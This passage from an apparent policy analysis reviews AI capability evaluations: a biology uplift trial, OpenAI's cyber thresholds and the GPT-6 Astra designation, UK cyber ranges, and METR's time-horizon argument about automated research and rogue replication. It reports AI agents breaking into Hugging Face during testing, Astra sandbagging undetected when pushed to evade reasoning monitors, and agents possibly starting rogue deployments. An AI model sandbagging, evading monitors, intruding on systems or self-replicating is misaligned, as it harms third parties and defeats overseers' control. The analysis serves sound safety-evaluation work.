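| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

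So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that participants with AI models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. Participants with AI models also got further through the procedures even when they did not finish, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

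The Active Site trial therefore supports the developers' claim that a model can score at expert level without giving much practical help. In Anthropic's own trial, where participants only wrote plans, Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold. Participants in the Active Site trial could use the same model, and their estimated gain was much smaller. The two trials measured different things, but both results are what one would expect if models help more with planning than with laboratory work.

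### How much the trial rules out

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about right. So few people in the internet group finished that the trial's main outcome, used as a danger test, had a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success and a 27% chance of missing a tripling. A doubling would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a tripling to about 17%. The pooled estimate is stronger evidence against a large effect, because its interval ends at 2.62, but it applies to an average task and not the whole sequence.

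Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Others also overestimated the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median prediction was 12% without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. This is a reason for caution about using specialists' opinions in place of a trial, although overestimates would lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

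The trial could also have underestimated what models can do for a determined novice. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that practice alone would not have been enough. In other respects, real work would be harder than the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so success would not have shown that someone could run the whole project alone.

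The trial is even weaker evidence about how much a model helps experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Passing it would therefore not clear a model at a tier defined by help to experts.

### Wrong advice, and newer models

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that comes from practice and is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, a better model would not help much, and the trial's result might hold for years.

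Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and notebooks and found a different obstacle. To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 of the participants with models had requested the right fragments and only 12 of those succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the main difficulty. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments, and some used those in the laboratory. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on step may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

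The models had often given bad advice on the computer-based step, even though Hong and colleagues had chosen them partly for their scores on questions about assembling DNA. This casts doubt on how well such questions predict useful advice. Newer tests cover more of the work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to check a model's plan for assembling DNA, but it still requires the whole plan in one reply and does not measure whether the plan improves laboratory results.

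SecureBio and RAND, a research institute whose staff worked on the reanalysis, conclude that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Better advice from the models does not establish how much better novices would do with it, but it does remove one of the reasons for the 2025 result. A developer should not use that result to clear a model released in late 2026. Most participants did most of their work with models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

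After learning the result, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of participants with models to finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. If they are right, a 2026 repeat of the same size would be very unlikely to detect the models' effect.

METR published a proposal by a member of the trial team to deal with the delay by running such trials about twice a year, covering several models at once, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for LAB-Bench. Time and skilled staff were scarcer than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. The proposal works only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it does not help with a model whose weights are already public.

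### Whether a low score is enough to clear a model

The trial's designers chose models that scored well on biology questions, so the trial cannot show whether a model that scores badly could still help in the laboratory. Other evidence suggests that developers should treat a low score with more caution than they did before 2025.

The old comparison with experts was the wrong one for measuring uplift, which depends on what a novice could do without the model. Novices with only the internet scored 5% on the virology test, so a model scoring 15% would have been below the experts' 22% but would still have had three times the novices' score. Novices' results also show that the questions are harder than some of the practical work. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, and five people completed the whole core sequence. They were not the same people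 who took the virology test, but they were also beginners with a search engine. A beginner mainly needs clear instructions for routine steps, and a model might be able to give those even if it can't solve problems that most virologists get wrong.

A computer-based test can also understate what a model can achieve in the laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested whether a model could write code for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. In the laboratory, researchers tried to run the code and showed the model any error messages. It fixed the errors in one round, and all three experiments produced the correct DNA. The model did worse in the simulated test. It could have checked its code with the simulation software, but the researchers suspect that it did not always do so thoroughly. Three experiments are a small sample, but a developer relying on the simulation alone would have underestimated what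 the model could do for a user who reports errors to it.

People using a model can sometimes score higher than the model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues scored 28% with models, while the best model alone scored 21%. Some of the novices had found the questions online, which may explain part of the gap. On most question sets, the models scored higher alone than the novices did with them.

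A low score may also come from refusals. Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal as zero on one of their tasks, so a capable model could have looked incapable by declining to answer. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge, refusal and harm separately in 12 commercial models. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, tested refusal by applying pressure over several rounds, and measured harm by grading how usable a model's answers were when it complied. Across the models, the correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and Jin and colleagues concluded that "no score determines the others". Twelve models are too few to show how closely the three scores are related. Most of the knowledge questions covered ordinary science, and the study included no laboratory work.

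FUSE's scoring rules create a practical problem, whatever the true correlations are. An empty reply counts as a wrong answer in the knowledge test and as a successful refusal in the refusal test. If a company's filter blocks the reply, the model therefore appears both to lack the knowledge and to be well protected. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter, so a developer that wants to clear a model because it lacks an ability has to test a version that answers.

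## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyberattack, and the British test ranges

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically than biological threats. Without a laboratory or a pathogen, a tester can build a copy of a company's network, or install a web browser on an isolated machine, and let the model attack it. Developers therefore have less reason to use a lower-level test to judge a higher level of danger, but OpenAI did so for its o3 model in April 2025. In the summer of 2026, it directly tested a new model, GPT-6 Astra, for the higher level and found that the model had reached it.

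### What the two levels mean

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous. A Critical model opens a new route "with no ready precedent". For cyberattack, a model can reach each level in either of two ways. A *zero-day* is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A *hardened system* is one whose owners have closed the usual ways in.

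| Level | The model can do either of these | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets; or automate the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in practice | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against the model acting on its own before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help; or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | Safeguards during development; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what would be good enough |

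Almost by definition, a model that reaches Critical for cyberattack also reaches High. A model that can exploit zero-days in many hardened systems has automated the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses, which is enough for High. A model that can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target can presumably also run an ordinary operation against a softer one, which is also enough for High. The overlap is less certain for OpenAI's biology levels, because they move from helping novices to helping experts. For cyberattack, the main risk in ruling out Critical because a model tested below High is that the tests for High missed the ability.

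OpenAI's procedure allows one set of test results to clear a model at both the High and Critical levels. Automated tests come first, each with a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign of danger. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, "may conclude that the model does not have High or Critical capability". The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside firm, and it decides when a model is close enough to Critical to need one.

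The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI removed them in April 2025 because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. The ratings therefore no longer distinguish a model far below High from one just below it, and readers have to use the test scores to work out how close a model is.

### From o3 to Astra

OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini describes two kinds of cyber test. The first was a set of over 100 capture-the-flag challenges. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 89% of the high-school-level challenges, 68% of the college-level ones and 59% of the professional-level ones. The second used two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack and chain several weaknesses together. No model solved either range unaided or with a rough plan as a hint. o3 and o4-mini succeeded only when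 OpenAI gave them part of the solution code.

An outside firm, Pattern Labs, found similar results. o3 solved 16 of the firm's 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

OpenAI judged o3 to be below High and did not mention Critical in its summary of the cyber results, so it implicitly cleared the model for Critical too. The range results support the Critical clearance better than the High decision. OpenAI ran the larger range 30 times in each setting, and 30 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per run. At that rate, an attacker with 12 tries would succeed about 70% of the time. o3 might therefore still be able to break into a small simulated shop, but the results leave very little doubt that it could not break into many of the best-defended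 systems in the world.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber for the first time when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. From then on, OpenAI needed separate evidence that its leading models lacked the Critical ability. In August, OpenAI stated that its previous models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". OpenAI did not explain there which tests had ruled out Critical for each model.

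In the same statement, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. By September 1 it had more evidence, and it designated Astra Critical. The most direct evidence, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came from two attacks on real software in a laboratory setting. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Breaking into the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws.

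Another outside firm, Irregular, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are not easy to reconcile with a definition that requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", or with the statement by Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

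The difference may be partly due to effort, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The two may also have used different thresholds for "hardened". Even so, OpenAI's own experts attacked only two targets, so the designation was a judgement that leaned towards caution. The framework permits this because the group decides on all the evidence together rather than on any single score.

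| Date | Model | Decision | How OpenAI dealt with Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | Below High | Not discussed in the summary of cyber results; excluded by implication |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Excluded, according to a later statement that names no tests |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out | Tested directly, with preliminary results |
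| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Tested directly |
| September 22, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | High, below Critical | Automated tests and comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol |

The last row shows what OpenAI does now that its leading models no longer pass at High. It has retired its two main tests for High in cyber because models solve nearly all the tasks in them. It cleared the cheaper models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna of Critical by comparing them with other models. GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was below Critical, and Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI used the same reasoning in biology, where it skipped the Critical tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test.

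On a cyber test using recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Sol built a working attack at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never did, well below Astra's 31.5%. This comparison is only as reliable as the earlier verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's account of the automated cyber tests doesn't give a score that would mark a model as Critical.

### What a late finding costs

Safeguards for a Critical model are required during development, so if OpenAI tests only the finished model, it learns too late that they were needed. METR raised a related concern after testing o3. According to OpenAI's summary, METR said outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests of a fully trained model, and suggested testing during development as well. The framework allows this, because OpenAI can select a version partway through training for testing if it forecasts a severe risk before release.

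OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its safeguards for Astra that August. After the finding of August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, where it had previously required this only in training and evaluation. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. It also required stricter isolation from the internet for all work on Astra, and on August 18 a significant number of jobs were still waiting to meet the new standard.

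Not all of these burdens come from the Critical finding. OpenAI had already begun to tighten its controls because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the break-in. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. But the finding came when the model was nearly ready, so OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems and prepare a product launch in the same few weeks. Testing for Critical earlier would have spread that work out and shortened any period in which Astra had the ability but OpenAI still handled it as a High model.

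### How long a clearance lasts

The first Critical model came 208 days, or just under seven months, after the first High model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The previous step, from o3 to GPT-5.3-Codex, took about ten months.

Astra is a different model from GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI tested it separately, so this does not mean that GPT-5.3-Codex lost its clearance in September. But the broader assurance that OpenAI's best model was still a whole level away from Critical lasted seven months. If a company's best model takes seven months to climb from one level to the next, and the company last checked at a random point in the climb, there is a 43% chance (3/7) that its best model has crossed into the next level three months after the check. To keep this chance below 10%, the company would have to check about every three weeks.

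The real interval could be longer or shorter. OpenAI may have treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High before the model had fully reached that level, which would mean the climb was faster than the dates suggest. If OpenAI was also cautious about Astra, the climb was slower than that. One interval at one company is also weak evidence for predicting the next. But it is enough to show that OpenAI's schedule for reviewing the framework is too slow, because OpenAI promises a review at least once a year and a model went from one level to the next in less than a year.

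A developer that waits until a model reaches the lower level before starting on tests and safeguards for the higher one may have only half a year to build both.

### The British ladder

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, arranges its cyber tests by realism, from single isolated problems to a simulated attack on a network that takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

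Ten attempts with each version are too few to establish how much the model improved between April and May. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more of them 18% of the time. The change since Opus 4.6 is more informative, because a developer whose model stopped halfway on average might reasonably have thought that complete attacks were some way off.

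Simple arithmetic shows why single tasks would have given little warning. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and an attempt ends at the first failure. The table gives the chance per step that would produce each of the Institute's results.

| Result on the 32-step attack | Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 steps (Opus 4.6) | 95.3% | 22% |
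| 3 of 10 attempts finished (Mythos Preview, April) | 96.3% | 30% |
| 6 of 10 attempts finished (newer version, May) | 98.4% | 60% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 95% to 98% nearly triples the share of complete attacks. On a test of single steps, both rates would look like saturation, and a tester would probably have stopped paying attention to the difference.

Real steps are not equally hard. A model could average 16 steps because it always gets stuck on the seventeenth. It would never finish until it learned to do that step, and then it might finish often. An average over many other tasks would not show this either.

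OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. o3 solved 59% of professional-level challenges but neither of the ranges, although the smaller range was deliberately similar to a capture-the-flag exercise. The single tasks therefore made the model look more capable than it was. OpenAI said the individual steps in the larger range were not new. The difficulty was in finding the weaknesses, putting the steps in order and noticing what had worked.

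Easier tests can hide a large difference between stronger models. On a public test of finding flaws in browser software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1% and Astra scored 85.4%. An internal test used 22 targets resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems, and nearly all the targets contained zero-days. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into 1 target and Astra broke into 10.

Clearing a model on a lower-level test would be dangerous if the model did badly on single tasks but well on a whole attack. No model in these results did so, and low scores on single tasks therefore remain a fair reason to clear a weak model. The leading models no longer get low scores, so their results on single tasks can't be used to clear them or to predict how soon they will complete a whole attack.

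The Institute's range is also more relevant to High than to Critical. A model that finishes 32 steps in a row can run a whole operation, which is part of OpenAI's definition of High. Critical requires zero-days in hardened systems or a new kind of attack, and a simulated network tests for those only if its designers make it as hard to enter as a real one.

### What more effort brings out

OpenAI's framework sets a demanding standard for elicitation. Testers are to use the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses, and to fine-tune the model if attackers will be able to do so. OpenAI still regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI's results show that scores can depend heavily on the test conditions. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, so a larger token budget lets a model work for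 longer.

| What changed | Model | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens, finding browser flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 66% | 79.1% |
| More tokens, building attacks from known flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | Below 22.1% | 30.3% |
| Counting a challenge as solved after one success, instead of averaging over attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 60% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 90% |
| Access to the version for vetted defenders, which refuses less | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |

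The first two lower figures are estimates from OpenAI's comparison with GPT-6 Sol, which used fewer tokens. The middle rows come from Irregular's test of long attacks, which had only ten challenges.

The largest effect, in the last row, comes from Astra's safeguards, not its skill. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% in the version for defenders. A tester who used the ordinary version would mostly have measured its refusals.

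Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, so it would have failed a test limited to one day. A Critical model would most help patient attackers with large budgets, such as states, and they would not stop after a day. A developer that wants to clear a model of Critical should therefore let it run for at least as long as such an attacker would.

The same budget also buys more with each new model. On a test of analysing programs without their source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter of the tokens. Irregular estimated that a success with Astra would cost about a third as much at the same price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget therefore gets both a better model and more attempts. A developer's tests keep up with such an attacker if their budget is fixed in dollars, but not if the number of attempts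 is fixed.

Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one that worked. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on the same test and at most 5.5% on the newer flaws, though some of the drop is because the older test gives credit for partial progress. Such errors lead to unnecessary safeguards, which are expensive but much less serious than wrongly clearing a model.

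Future clearances may face the more basic problem of models deliberately underperforming on the tests. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra does so unprompted, and in the company's alignment tests, Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

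In the British Institute's tests for the system card, Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute plans to monitor its cyber tests by reading summaries of a model's reasoning, but up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing on long simulated attacks. The Institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitoring. Under OpenAI's framework, if testers cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI should assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. This sensible rule means that a developer cannot treat a low score as a pass unless it can trust the score.

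### Revision and criticism of the framework

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It designated Astra under the old version, which was still in force in late 2026. On August 7, OpenAI defended that version, saying it had already guided the company as its models approached High in biology in 2025. On August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and said that it needed a broader approach, covering monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

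The delay matters because the framework describes in detail what safeguards for High might look like, but not for Critical. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified a standard. After August 7, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI judged that the safeguards now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This arguably complied with the framework, since in early August OpenAI had only failed to rule Critical out, and it defined stricter requirements within two weeks. But it wrote those requirements when it already had the model and wanted to release it, a situation that setting a standard in advance is supposed to prevent.

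The Hugging Face break-in supports a different criticism, that developers should not treat even a correct finding that a model is below Critical as permission to test it under light controls. OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber test before OpenAI had designated any model Critical, so such a finding would not have prevented the harm. Astra was not involved. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. That is reassuring about customers' use of its models, but those safeguards evidently did not apply during testing. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

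The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Each company could then cite another's weak safeguards to justify weakening its own. To address this, the framework requires OpenAI to confirm the competitor's release, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions would slow the weakening of safeguards across companies, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

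OpenAI has the same discretion over clearances. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership can accept them, reject them or decide without the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but the framework doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to agree before a model counts as below Critical.

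## METR's inference from task length to automated research and self-replication

In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks and used the score to judge two dangers that it did not test. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise causes an explosive rise in AI abilities. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems get the resources they need to run without humans and keep anyone from shutting them down. METR judged both unlikely for this model and, if past trends continued, for any model OpenAI might develop in the next six months.

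METR regards automated research and self-replication as precursors to AI taking control from humanity, and thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low if AI systems lack both abilities. Its argument therefore makes two inferences, first from performance on software tasks to these abilities, and then from the abilities to the risk of takeover. METR's measurements all concern the first inference. It concedes that the second has a gap, because AI agents could sabotage work at an AI company without having either ability.

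### Measuring models in human hours

A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

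To get these times, Kwa and colleagues had professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks, for more than 2,500 hours in total, and averaged the successful attempts. They estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

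Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so a model should solve half of the tasks whose length equals its horizon.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The curve through those two points implies a success rate of about 16% on tasks that take a person 20 hours, so the model should sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon. METR also tried two projects that it thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours, a text adventure game and a program that recommends times and places for stargazing. The model and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts. If the true success rate were 16%, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in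 six, so the result is only weak evidence for the curve.

### From the horizon to the two dangers

| Step | METR's figure or judgement |
|---|---|
| Measured 50% horizon | 2 h 42 min (95% interval 75 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Measured 80% horizon | About 30 min (95% interval 9 to 80 min) |
| Upper projection of the 50% horizon for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |
| Upper limit, allowing for other ways of projecting | 20 h |
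| Models with a horizon below 20 h | Unlikely to pose either danger |

To make the projection, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. It also treated the model as 60 days older than it was, because OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally before the release. Without these precautions, the horizon would grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to about four and a half hours over the five months to April if it doubled every seven months, and to about six and a half hours if it doubled every four. METR's figure was therefore cautious as long as the trend held, but it did not allow for an exceptional breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power.

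The projection matters because both dangers can arise inside a company before it releases anything. If a developer clears only the finished model, it still doesn't know whether the stronger model it will be using internally two months later is safe.

METR had no test that showed where either danger begins, so its 20-hour limit is a judgement. It argued that speeding up research tenfold would require almost fully automating engineering. Reviewing and correcting an AI's code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time it would take to write the code, at least in some areas, which would keep the speed-up there below tenfold. METR expected that even at its upper projection, agents would fail more than 20% of day-long tasks, so people would still have to review their work. It had also found that benchmarks overstate how useful models are. In its early 2025 study, experienced open-source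 developers gained little or no productivity from AI, even though the models of the time had horizons of about an hour.

METR argued that self-replicating in a hostile world would be harder than passing a software test, because an agent hiding from the police and fraud investigators would have to carry out much more complex operations, much more reliably. METR had seen agents solve hour-long programming problems yet make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

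The case against a tenfold speed-up is weaker where people can easily check results. If the slope of the curve stayed the same, a model with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would solve about 42% of 20-hour tasks. A company that ran five agents on each task and could recognise a correct answer would get one 93% of the time, provided the attempts were independent. Some AI research has results that are easy to check. For example, a program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. But an average of 42% could mean that the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, and then more attempts would not help.

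Reliability may matter less for replication than METR assumed. Suppose a rogue copy succeeds in only one of every ten attempts to set up another copy, but gets 20 attempts before somebody shuts it down. It would leave two successors on average, and the population would grow. METR's evidence that models are clumsy outside software is still relevant, because each attempt would involve renting or stealing computers and avoiding detection. But the danger depends on how fast copies multiply compared with how fast people remove them, and a 50% success rate has no special significance in that comparison.

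### How far the checks reached

METR looked for reasons it might have underestimated the model. It examined failed attempts and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Removing them raised the estimates for both the model and the older GPT-5 by 28%. METR also looked for cheating, meaning attempts that appeared successful because the model had exploited a fault in the test. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and staff confirmed 14. Rescoring those 14 as failures lowered the estimate by more than a quarter, though they made up less than 4% of all attempts.

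METR thought that even the highest alternative estimate, 5 hours 15 minutes, was far from concerning. That is fair for the model itself, but METR's conclusion also covered the following six months, and it published a projection only for its main estimate. The other projections in the table assume that the alternative estimates would rise in the same proportion.

| Treatment of the data | Horizon in November 2025 | Upper projection for April 2026 |
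|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | About 17 h |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min | About 19 h |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min | About 26 h |

The last row is too pessimistic, since METR had good grounds for scoring clear cheating as failure. Removing broken tasks is easier to defend, although METR warned that looking for faults only among failed attempts is bound to raise the score. Removing those tasks alone closes about half the gap between the projection and the 20-hour limit.

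Other tool set-ups did not help the model. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, its horizon appeared to be under an hour, although METR could not run exactly the same tasks. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. More effort had raised some of OpenAI's cyber scores substantially, but METR seems to have been near the point where more effort stopped helping. METR thought it unlikely that the model was underperforming on purpose but could not rule it out.

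METR also asked how long a horizon its tasks could measure. It constructed a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR used these figures as a lower estimate of the longest horizon the test could measure. It had therefore not shown that the test could recognise a model with a 20-hour horizon, as the test would have needed to do if the projection had been wrong.

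### What OpenAI vouched for

Some of what METR needed to know could come only from OpenAI. METR had used an "assurance checklist" for the first time that summer with GPT-5, and wrote in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave assurances of this kind:

- It had not suppressed the relevant abilities in the model, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
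- METR's results fitted the trend that OpenAI expected from its increases in effective compute.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR said it had not independently verified the assurances and had assumed they were true.

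METR's argument relies heavily on OpenAI's assurances. METR could study past trends from outside, but only OpenAI knew whether it was about to train a model with far more computing power, or had a method that would make the trend useless. METR chose its 60-day allowance before receiving any information from OpenAI about it, and says that what it learned later supported the 20-hour limit. Readers cannot check this, or tell whether a false assurance would have changed the conclusion slightly or overturned it.

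OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material. The schedule was tight. On November 12, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the model it was testing, so METR had to collect its main results after that date. It sent OpenAI a draft on November 14.

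METR obtained better terms the following year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could remove their own confidential information and could withdraw without public notice until they had approved its release. Direct access lets METR rely less on what a company says its models can do, but METR still has to rely on the company's account of what it plans to do next.

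### What happened after the projection

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, as Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is longer than METR's upper projection for April. But that projection was for OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had about half the horizon of Opus 4.6, or roughly 6 hours, well below the April projection.

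Another problem with the comparison is that METR changed its set of tasks in between. In January, METR (2026) moved to a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. With the change, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. If the November projection had risen by as much, it would have been almost 21 hours, just over the limit. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

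The safety margin between 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours is a factor of about 1.5, so a single revision of the test used up a margin that METR had meant to cover six months of progress.

METR's judgement about replication has more support than its forecast. In its report on early 2026, METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. These were the four companies' most capable models, and some probably had longer horizons than anything OpenAI offered in November. METR also expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the finding gives little assurance about late-2026 models.

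### A test at its ceiling

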